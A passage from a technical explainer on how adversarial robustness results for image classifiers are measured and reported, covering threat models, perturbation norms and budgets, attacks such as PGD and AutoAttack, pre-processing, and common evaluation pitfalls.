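# Reporting conditions for adversarial robustness evaluations: training setup, pre-processing and threat model

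## What a robust accuracy figure measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "truck". Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. This percentage depends on both the model and the test conditions, so readers need to know the conditions to interpret it.

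An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Changes too small for a person to notice made an image classifier label a series of pictures "ostrich".

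Adversarial changes lower accuracy far more than random noise does. In the same experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the difference to the way networks add up their inputs. A picture has thousands of values, and each one contributes a little to the output. If the adversary pushes every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, the small effects add up, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

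### The budget and how to measure it

A robustness test needs a threat model because an adversary without limits could replace the image with another one. A threat model typically states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). An adversary with complete knowledge of the model is called "white-box", and one without it is called "black-box". The capabilities are the changes the adversary may make, which for images are usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm on a stated scale.

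The two most common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If an adversary changes one value of a four-value picture by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05. If it instead changes all four values by 0.03, the L∞ norm falls to 0.03 but the L2 norm rises to 0.06, so which change is larger depends on the norm.

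The L∞ and L2 norms differ much more on real images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. The usual L∞ budget for it is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Changing every value by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

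### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success rate

Suppose a model correctly labels 850 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures, a clean accuracy of 85%. An attack then finds adversarial examples for 340 of those 850. The model's robust accuracy is 51%, because 510 of the 1,000 pictures survive. The 150 that the model got wrong from the start count as failures, since an adversary can always choose to change nothing.

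The definition of attack success rate is less settled. Over the 850 pictures that the model originally got right, the rate is 340/850, or 40%. Over the whole test set, counting every picture that the model gets wrong after the attack, it is 49%. The first convention is common. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) typically considers only pictures whose unaltered version the model classified correctly, and *MissClick* (2026), on attacks against models that output click coordinates on a screen, uses the same kind of denominator. However, Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong. Papers therefore need to report both the denominator and the criterion for success with the rate. Under the first convention, robust accuracy is the clean accuracy times one minus the success rate,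 here 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51.

### How an attack produces the number, and why it is an upper bound

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the strongest attack of its type in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. For an L∞ budget, it works as follows.

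1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of pixel values, and return to step 2.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four upward steps, and it stays there if the gradient still points upwards. The older fast gradient sign method takes one large step.

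True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020, *RobustBench*), so evaluators run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore at least as high as the true one for any finite set of attacks.

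Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weak points in PGD: its fixed step size and the usual loss function (cross-entropy), whose gradient shrinks to zero when the model is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
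- the same method with a loss that does not depend on how large the model's output scores are;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

A picture counts as lost if any of the four succeeds.

One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% under one attack and to 0.00% under a second attack with the same perturbation budget. The model had no robustness within that budget. The first attack mostly failed because it followed useless gradients, a problem called gradient masking.

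A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. A gap this small is unusual, because proven bounds often fall far below the accuracy measured under attack, especially for models that were not trained to be provably robust.

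### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the model on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label, δ for the adversary's change, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which searches for the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. Each training step runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images. With ten attack steps, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

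In the RobustBench comparison for an L2 budget of 0.5, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while the best robust model at the time had 95.74% clean accuracy and 82.32% robust accuracy. Robustness depends on the set S used in training, and training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in another norm.

### Published figures that did not hold

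Concern about reported robustness dates mainly from 2018 to 2020. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all claimed to withstand a white-box adversary. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially under the original threat models.

Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomised components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. This work led to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry. Researchers still use it; for example, *A combination of noise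 and bilateral filters* (2026) compares its models with the leaderboard's top entries.

### From photograph to first layer

A photograph goes through a series of operations, called pre-processing, before it reaches the network's first layer. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists these operations for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The table shows how the version for the model's original weights changes a sample photograph of 517 by 606 pixels.

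| Step | The photograph afterwards | Where a perturbation could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the file | 517 × 606 pixels, three whole numbers from 0 to 255 each | Point 1: the full photograph |
| Resizing the shorter side to 256 | 256 × 300 pixels | |
| Cropping the centre | 224 × 224 pixels | |
| Scaling | the same pixels, values from 0 to 1 | Point 2: the cropped image |
| Standardisation | values from about −2.1 to 2.6 | Point 3: the network's input |
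| First layer | | |

Standardisation subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes 0.784 after scaling and 1.31 after standardisation. The crop discards about a third of the resized picture. Resizing and cropping together reduce the photograph's roughly 940,000 values to about 150,000, which the network receives.

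Pixel space is the image as the adversary supplies it, with values from 0 to 1, before model-specific pre-processing. If the adversary supplies the full photograph, pixel space is point 1, with the values divided by 255 to change the units. Many tests assume that the adversary supplies an image already cut to size, in which case pixel space is point 2. Model input space is point 3, the values that reach the first layer. The same ε describes different changes at points 2 and 3 because standardisation stretches the scale.

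The steps also differ from model to model. The newer ResNet-50 weights call for resizing to 232 pixels instead of 256, and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* page warns that there is no standard way to pre-process an image. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that craft examples on one model and use them against another, found that earlier tests often skipped the target model's resizing and cropping.

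### The network and the whole system

A test at point 2 or 3 measures the robustness of the network alone, which someone comparing two training methods may reasonably want. Someone deploying a classifier needs a test at point 1, which measures the robustness of the whole system, including pre-processing. Either figure can be higher.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The network reads short windows of signals from two beam-loss monitors. The software first subtracts each window's mean, divides by the window's standard deviation and pads the result with zeros to a fixed length. An attack on the pre-processed input can change the padding zeros or give the window a non-zero mean. No real signal could produce such an input, so the attack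 violates its own threat model and can make the system look weaker than it is.

Pre-processing can also introduce a vulnerability that testing the network alone would miss. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which the adversary alters a large image so that it looks unchanged at full size but becomes a different image when scaled down. The network may label the scaled-down image correctly, but that label is wrong for the image the system was given.

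Testing the system requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of all its components. Passing altered images through a filter that the attack ignored is a much weaker test. *MissClick* includes a test of this weaker kind, using image compression and blurring. Its attacks succeeded far less often after filtering, but the paper states that this does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the filter.

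### Confounders

A confounder is a condition that differs between two compared results and could by itself explain the gap. For example, papers A and B might have equally good training methods, with both models scoring 50% under AutoAttack. If paper A tests with ten steps of PGD and reports 56%, while paper B tests with AutoAttack and reports 50%, a reader comparing the two figures will credit method A with a six-point advantage that comes entirely from the weaker attack.

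Now suppose that both papers use AutoAttack, but paper A trained on an additional half a million images and again reports 56%. This time the measurement is sound and model A really is more robust, but the gain comes from the extra images rather than the method. Repeating the test with a stronger attack would expose a weak evaluation, but only retraining under matched conditions can remove the effect of the extra data.

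Papers once routinely compared robust accuracy scores measured against different attacks. Carlini (2018) wrote in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that the most common comparison in the literature was between a new defence's score against fixed, existing attacks and an older defence's score against adaptive attacks. Training data can also differ, and RobustBench marks entries that used extra data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

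## Threat model and attack effort

Two papers that report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may differ in any part of the threat model and in attack effort, meaning the choice of attack and the amount of computation used for it. The threat model determines the true robust accuracy, and attack effort determines how much the evaluation overestimates it.

A threat model is useful even when nobody expects a real attacker. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. The threat model also determines which attacks can refute the claim. If researchers claim that a defence withstands L2 changes of at most 1.5, an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 may reveal a real weakness, but it does not refute the claim.

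### The adversary's goal

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it must produce a chosen label, not just any wrong one. Suppose that after a targeted attack on 1,000 images, the model gives the target label for 100, another wrong label for 150 and the right label for 750. The attack missed its target on 900 images, so a paper could report that the model resisted 90% of attacks, but its accuracy under attack is 75%. An untargeted attack would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

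"Targeted" can also describe how an attack searches. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, steer some attack runs towards the most likely wrong labels, one at a time, but count any wrong label as a success. This targeting makes the attack stronger and lowers the robust accuracy.

In some applications, attackers benefit from only one direction of error. Malware authors want a malicious program to pass as harmless and gain nothing from the reverse mistake, so a robust accuracy averaged over both classes includes failures that no attacker would seek.

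### What the adversary knows about the model

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu et al.) divides black-box adversaries into three kinds. A transfer adversary crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. A score-based adversary can query the target and see its output probabilities, while a decision-based adversary sees only the final label.

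The table gives the accuracy of four of their CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255. BIM is an iterative attack almost identical to PGD. NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks, limited to 20,000 queries. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training. Random self-ensemble is a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions.

| Model | Clean | White-box (BIM) | Transfer (BIM) | Score-based (NES) | Score-based (NATTACK) |
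|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

Under the transfer attack, the undefended model scores as well as the adversarially trained one, although it has no white-box robustness. The choice of substitute model probably explains much of this. Dong and colleagues crafted the transferred examples on the TRADES model (and used the PGD-trained model to attack TRADES), because examples made on the weaker models rarely fooled those two. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial examples transfer better between models that share a training strategy, so an undefended substitute would probably have fooled the undefended target more often. Because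 a transfer result depends on both models, it means little unless the paper names the substitute.

The random self-ensemble scores 79.7% under NES and 48.6% under NATTACK, although both attacks have the same knowledge and query limit. Dong and colleagues attribute its resistance to the randomness of its predictions, which makes NES's gradient estimates unreliable. TRADES scores slightly lower under NATTACK than under the white-box attack. A white-box adversary can also run every black-box attack, so a lower score under a black-box attack means the white-box attack was too weak.

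The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. Zheng and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box, but note that a recent survey reserves the word for attacks that query the target. If a paper reports "black-box robust accuracy" without further detail, readers cannot tell whether the adversary could query the model.

### Whether the adversary knows the defence

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and allow the defender only small secrets, comparable to an encryption key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an adversary who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Fresh random noise for every input meets these conditions, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, because an adversary can recover it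 by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Some papers instead test against a "zero-knowledge" adversary, who does not know that the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this case, because surviving such an attack is a bare minimum and gives no evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how many steps an attack runs and whether it takes the defence into account. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-examined a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, which adds an extra output class for suspicious inputs. Accuracy was 75% under the original style of attack, partly because the attack sometimes steered images into the rejection class and got stuck there. Accuracy fell to 3% under an attack that used more steps and took the rejection class into account.

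### Norm, budget and query limit

A model's robust accuracy depends on the norm and budget of the attack. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ changes. Its accuracy was 51.0% under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, 59.3% under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and 4.7% under L1 attacks with a budget of 12 (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes).

Even within one norm, the budget varies between benchmarks. For L2 on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues fix ε at 1.0, twice the usual 0.5, when they vary attack strength. For L∞ on ImageNet, Dong and colleagues use 16/255, while Scionis and colleagues use 4/255.

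Query limits are easy to confuse with attack effort. A query limit is part of the threat model when an adversary can only send requests to a model, because the model's owner can cap the number of requests. A white-box adversary has no such cap, so if a paper evaluates a model with ten steps of PGD, the ten steps are the evaluators' attack effort, and an adversary with the weights could run more.

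### ε = 0.031 and ε = 8/255

The rounded L∞ budget ε = 0.031 is about 1.2% smaller than ε = 8/255 (about 0.03137), though many papers treat the two as the same. A budget of 0.031 corresponds to 7.905 steps on the 0–255 scale.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) lists TRADES models retrained with ε = 0.031 and ε = 8/255. For two models with the same architecture and training settings apart from ε, AutoAttack accuracy is 54.64% at 0.031 and 53.80% at 8/255. This 0.84-point gap is large enough to affect a ranking, because three neighbouring entries in the AutoAttack leaderboard that the paper reproduces score 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%.

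However, the gap does not measure the effect of ε. The two models have different clean accuracies, 85.34% and 85.48%, and clean accuracy cannot depend on the test budget, so the models must come from separate training runs. Training involves randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so even runs with identical settings end with somewhat different robust accuracies.

The gap varies across the other matched pairs. Over seven settings, it ranges from 0.84 points in favour of 0.031 to 0.32 points in favour of 8/255. Pang and colleagues also trained the model from the 0.84-point pair five times. The mean was 54.28% (standard deviation 0.24) for 0.031 and 53.94% (standard deviation 0.10) for 8/255. The average gap is 0.34 points, less than half the gap in the single pair.

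A rough calculation gives an effect of similar size. These models lose about 31 points of accuracy between a budget of zero and 8/255, or about four points per step on the 0–255 scale. A budget smaller by a tenth of a step should then raise robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the slope near 8/255 need not equal the average slope. Testing one fixed model under both budgets would isolate the effect of the budget. The model's true robust accuracy cannot be lower under the smaller budget.

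### Which images count

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 test images. It classifies 800 images correctly, and 500 of those remain correct under attack, so the attack breaks 300. The attack success rate for this result could be reported in at least three ways.

| Images counted as successes | Divided by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 that the attack broke | 800 originally right | 37.5% |
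| 300 that the attack broke | all 1,000 | 30% |
| 500 that are wrong after the attack | all 1,000 | 50% |

For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues use the definition that gives 37.5%, but for targeted attacks they divide by all inputs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition that gives 50%, so the success rate and the robust accuracy always add up to 100%. Readers cannot convert the 37.5% to robust accuracy without the clean accuracy. A rate of 37.5% over correctly classified images means a robust accuracy of 50% for this model, but 59.4% for a model with a clean accuracy of 95%.

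The same choice can affect robust accuracy. If evaluators first discard the images that the model gets wrong and then report the share of the remaining images that survive the attack, the result here is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. That figure leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes and favours models with low clean accuracy.

Many evaluators test only part of the test set because strong attacks take a lot of compute. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images for each model and norm, and Pintor and colleagues used 100. For a robust accuracy near 50%, random sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about one point with 10,000 images, three points with 1,000 and ten points with 100. A sample of 100 is enough to show that a defence falls from 75% to 3%, but not to rank two defences at 52% and 55%. Testing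 both models on the same images removes some of this error, but comparing results from two papers that each drew their own subset does not.

### Steps, restarts and loss

Pang and colleagues attacked a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in many ways, always with an L∞ budget of 8/255, so every difference in the table comes from the attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SPSA (estimates gradients from queries), 10,000 steps | 61.69% |
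| PGD, 10 steps, 5 restarts | 53.58% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 1 restart | 52.45% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 restarts | 52.31% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 restarts, step size cut from 2/255 to 0.5/255 | 52.63% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 restarts, C&W loss | 50.55% |
| AutoAttack | 48.51% |

A hundred times more steps lowered the figure by about one point. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the C&W loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others, lowered it by almost two more. AutoAttack lowered it by another two. More computation does not explain AutoAttack's advantage. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts can take 20,000 forward and backward passes per image, whereas Scionis and colleagues recorded about 5,100 for AutoAttack on a model of similar robustness. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

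No attack loss is best for every model. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two PGD variants, which differ only in whether they use cross-entropy or a scale-independent loss, on several broken defences. Against defensive distillation, which makes the network's outputs extremely confident, accuracy was 99% under cross-entropy and 0% under the scale-independent loss. Against a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, accuracy was 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under the scale-independent loss.

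Measured robustness depends on how evaluators combine restarts, because attacks from different random starting points can break different images. Suppose three runs on ten images each break five. Run 1 breaks images 1 to 5, run 2 breaks images 2 to 6, and run 3 breaks images 1 to 4 and image 7. The average accuracy over the runs is 50%, and so is the accuracy in the worst run. But the three runs together break seven images, so the worst-case accuracy per image is 30%. The adversary needs only one success on each image, so 30% is the right estimate. Testers who send a language model many versions of the same request face a similar choice.

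Two attacks with the same ε can differ in strength. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares two single-step attacks on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the full ε. The paper's "L∞-bounded" attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so values with smaller gradients move less. With ε = 0.1 and a gradient of (4, 1, −0.5), the sign method changes the input by (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the other attack by (0.1, 0.025, −0.0125). Both changes have an L∞ norm of 0.1. An undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under the sign method and 5.5 under the other attack.

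This distorted the comparison between defences. When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack used in its own training, the network trained on the weaker attack appeared most robust. Under the sign method at the largest budget, it lost 72.1 points, compared with 32.6 for the network trained on that method. The networks were small and the attacks weak, but the same error would occur at any scale if papers tested each defence only against the attack used to train it.

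### Detecting a failed attack

High robust accuracy can result from a robust model or a failed attack. To tell the two apart, Pintor and colleagues examined attacks as they ran. They describe six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with an automatic check and a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the gradient of that part |
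| Randomness or noise makes the gradient uninformative | The loss varies by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the input | Average the loss over many random samples |
| The code discards successful examples | The final point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point found |
| The attack stops too early | The best loss still improves by at least 1% over the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
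| The attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools the substitute but not the full system | Attack the full system |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

PGD keeps running after it finds an adversarial example, and a later step can undo the success. Pintor and colleagues' new finding was that the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point rather than the best one. Evaluations with these tools could therefore count an image as robust even though the attack had found an adversarial example for it.

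They then repaired the evaluations of several published defences. The robust accuracy of an ensemble defence fell from 48% to 0% when they increased the number of PGD steps from the 10 its designers had used to 100. A defence with a deliberately irregular activation function fell from 67% to 9% after averaging, more steps and a corrected implementation. The two PGD variants from AutoAttack had left that defence at 35% and 28%, so even a good standard attack can overstate robustness when the model violates the attack's assumptions. As a control, an ordinary adversarially trained model stayed at 48% and triggered none of the warnings.

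The warnings have limits, and their absence does not prove robustness. Pintor and colleagues also checked six strong published defences and judged all six evaluations unreliable, because an attack with no limit on perturbation size failed on between two and all ten of the sampled images. These failures show that the search can get stuck, but not how much the accuracy at 8/255 would fall. Pintor and colleagues also ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

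### Robustness curves and minimum-norm attacks

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. If each image has a smallest change that fools the model, the curve's height at ε is the share of images for which that change is larger than ε.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images without any attack, and the other four need L∞ perturbations of at least 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 before the model misclassifies them. Its clean accuracy is 80%, and its robust accuracy is 40% at ε = 0.03 and 20% at ε = 0.05.

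PGD tests one perturbation budget at a time, so evaluators have to repeat it at many budgets to plot robust accuracy against budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that alters the predicted label, so one run per image yields the whole curve. Like a single robust accuracy figure, the measured curve is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

Some papers report the median size of the adversarial perturbation instead of robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The median is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. For the PGD-trained model of Dong and colleagues, the median under BIM is 0.030 and the accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) is 48.3%, so the two figures correspond to almost the same point on the curve of accuracy against budget.

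### Comparing attacks and their implementations

Cinà and colleagues used such curves to compare attacks instead of models. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, with more than 800 configurations in total, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Earlier comparisons often gave every attack the same number of steps, which is unfair because some attacks use several passes per step, restart repeatedly or tune their own settings.

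AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts each forward and backward pass. When an attack reaches its limit, the wrapper stops it and keeps the smallest successful change found so far. This also repairs the common error of returning the last point. For every image, AttackBench then takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found, and these changes together form the curve of a combined best attack. An attack's score on one model, called local optimality, is

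$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

where ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero, A is the area under the curve of the attack in question and A* is the area under the combined curve. With a clean accuracy of 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.1, the product is 0.08. If the combined attack has an area of 0.03 and the tested attack an area of 0.04, the score is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. The average over all models gives the attack's global score. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better on any image, which still leaves room for an attack that nobody has included.

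Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. They say such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The benchmark also exposed five programming errors, and some implementations crashed under certain conditions. The name of an attack therefore doesn't fully describe it, and two papers that both cite APGD may have run tests of very different strength.

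Scionis and colleagues extended this work from single attacks to combinations. Their method starts with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and a fixed number of passes, and repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that improves the combined score most per pass. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes.

At AutoAttack's standard budgets, the largest combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L2, on 10 models for L1 and on 5 of the 13 for L∞. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for L2 and by 0.2 points less for L∞. AutoAttack therefore remains a sound choice for L∞, the most common test, but its L2 robust accuracies may be somewhat too high, especially on ImageNet. The new combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge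 that they cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide or block the gradient. AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

### One standard budget or a whole curve

Dong and colleagues argue that a comparison at one perturbation budget cannot establish that one defence is more robust than another. In their tests, TRADES had higher white-box accuracy than PGD-based adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15. Changing the number of attack steps produced similar reversals. They recommend plotting two curves, one of accuracy against perturbation budget and one of accuracy against attack strength.

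The reversal occurs far from the budget both models trained for. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, and 0.15 is about 38/255. At the standard 8/255, TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM. The reversal doesn't matter to someone who only cares about changes of up to 8/255.

Scionis and colleagues ranked models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞ on ImageNet all 10 models moved by at least two. These shifts probably overstate how much rankings depend on the budget, because the CIFAR-10 pool mixes models trained for different norms and many models score so close together that a few images out of 1,000 can swap their ranks. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

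In one L2 comparison, the order of two models depends on the attack budget. At the standard budget of 0.5, a model trained on L∞ perturbations has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than a model trained on three norms at once (71.1% against 58.9%), but at larger budgets the order reverses. Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, and on that measure the three-norm model is slightly ahead (60.4 against 59.5 on a scale of 0 to 100).

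Their area score removes the need to choose one ε, but it gives every budget equal weight, up to the point where even the best model for each image has failed. At large budgets, a change may be plainly visible or even alter what the image shows, and few applications need robustness there. The score also depends on the pool of models, so adding a new defence can change the scores of existing ones.

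With a single standard budget, everyone measures the same quantity, researchers cannot pick the budget that favors their method, and evaluators can concentrate their computation on one point. The main weakness is that a result at one budget does not show whether the attack failed. On a full curve, accuracy must eventually reach zero, because a large enough budget lets the adversary replace one image with another. If the measured curve levels off above zero, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

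Curves also allow comparisons with less computation. A stronger attack can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence already lies below an older one after 4,000 passes, further computation on the new defence cannot raise its curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to discard weak candidates with a third of the full computation. A better attack might also lower the older defence's curve, so the test shows whether the new defence beats the old result, but not which model is more robust.

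The evidence supports keeping the standard budget for the main comparisons and adding a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget to check them. If the attack was strong and the curve falls to zero, a lead at 8/255 is good evidence that a method is more robust at that budget. It is weak evidence about budgets several times larger, so a ranking at one budget does not justify a general claim that one method is more robust.

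## The scale on which the perturbation is measured

A perturbation budget of 8/255 is hard to interpret unless the paper states which scale it applies to. The usual threat model limits changes to pixel values between 0 and 1. Many networks receive standardised values, which cover a wider range, and an attack that adds 8/255 to those values changes the original pixels by only about 2/255. The attack code runs without error on either scale, and a paper can report "ε = 8/255" for both.

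### Converting a budget

PyTorch's *Normalize* documentation page writes standardisation as z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is a pixel value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its colour channel. If the adversary changes x by δ, the network receives

$$z' = \frac{x+\delta-\mu}{\sigma} = z + \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The mean cancels, so only σ affects the size of the perturbation. An L∞ budget of ε in pixel space corresponds to ε/σ in model input space, while a budget of ε in model input space allows a change of only σε to the pixels.

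The ImageNet values for red are μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, which Foolbox's *Examples* documentation page also uses. With these values, a red value of 200 reaches the network as 1.307. If the adversary raises it to 208, the network receives 1.444, an increase of 0.137 (8/255 divided by 0.229). If the attack instead adds 8/255 (0.031) to the standardised value, the red value rises only to about 201.8.

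On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the pixel values is close to 0.25 in every channel. An L∞ budget of 8/255 applied after standardisation therefore corresponds to about 2/255 in pixel space, and an L2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.125.

The step size needs the same conversion. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) tests networks that predict movements of the gold price from charts. It defines the budget on pixel values and, when the attack runs on standardised values, divides both ε and the step size by σ. Converting only ε would weaken the attack. With σ = 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255 in model input space, but ten unconverted steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 20/255, which is 5/255 in pixel terms.

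The same mistake can occur in adversarial training. A team that generates its training examples with ε = 8/255 after standardisation has trained the network against changes of about 2/255 in pixel space. If someone else then tests the network at 8/255 in pixel space, it will probably do badly, and a reader may wrongly blame the training method.

### Channels with different spreads

For the L2 norm, a single conversion factor exists only if all channels have the same σ. An L2 budget of ε applied after standardisation allows every change that satisfies

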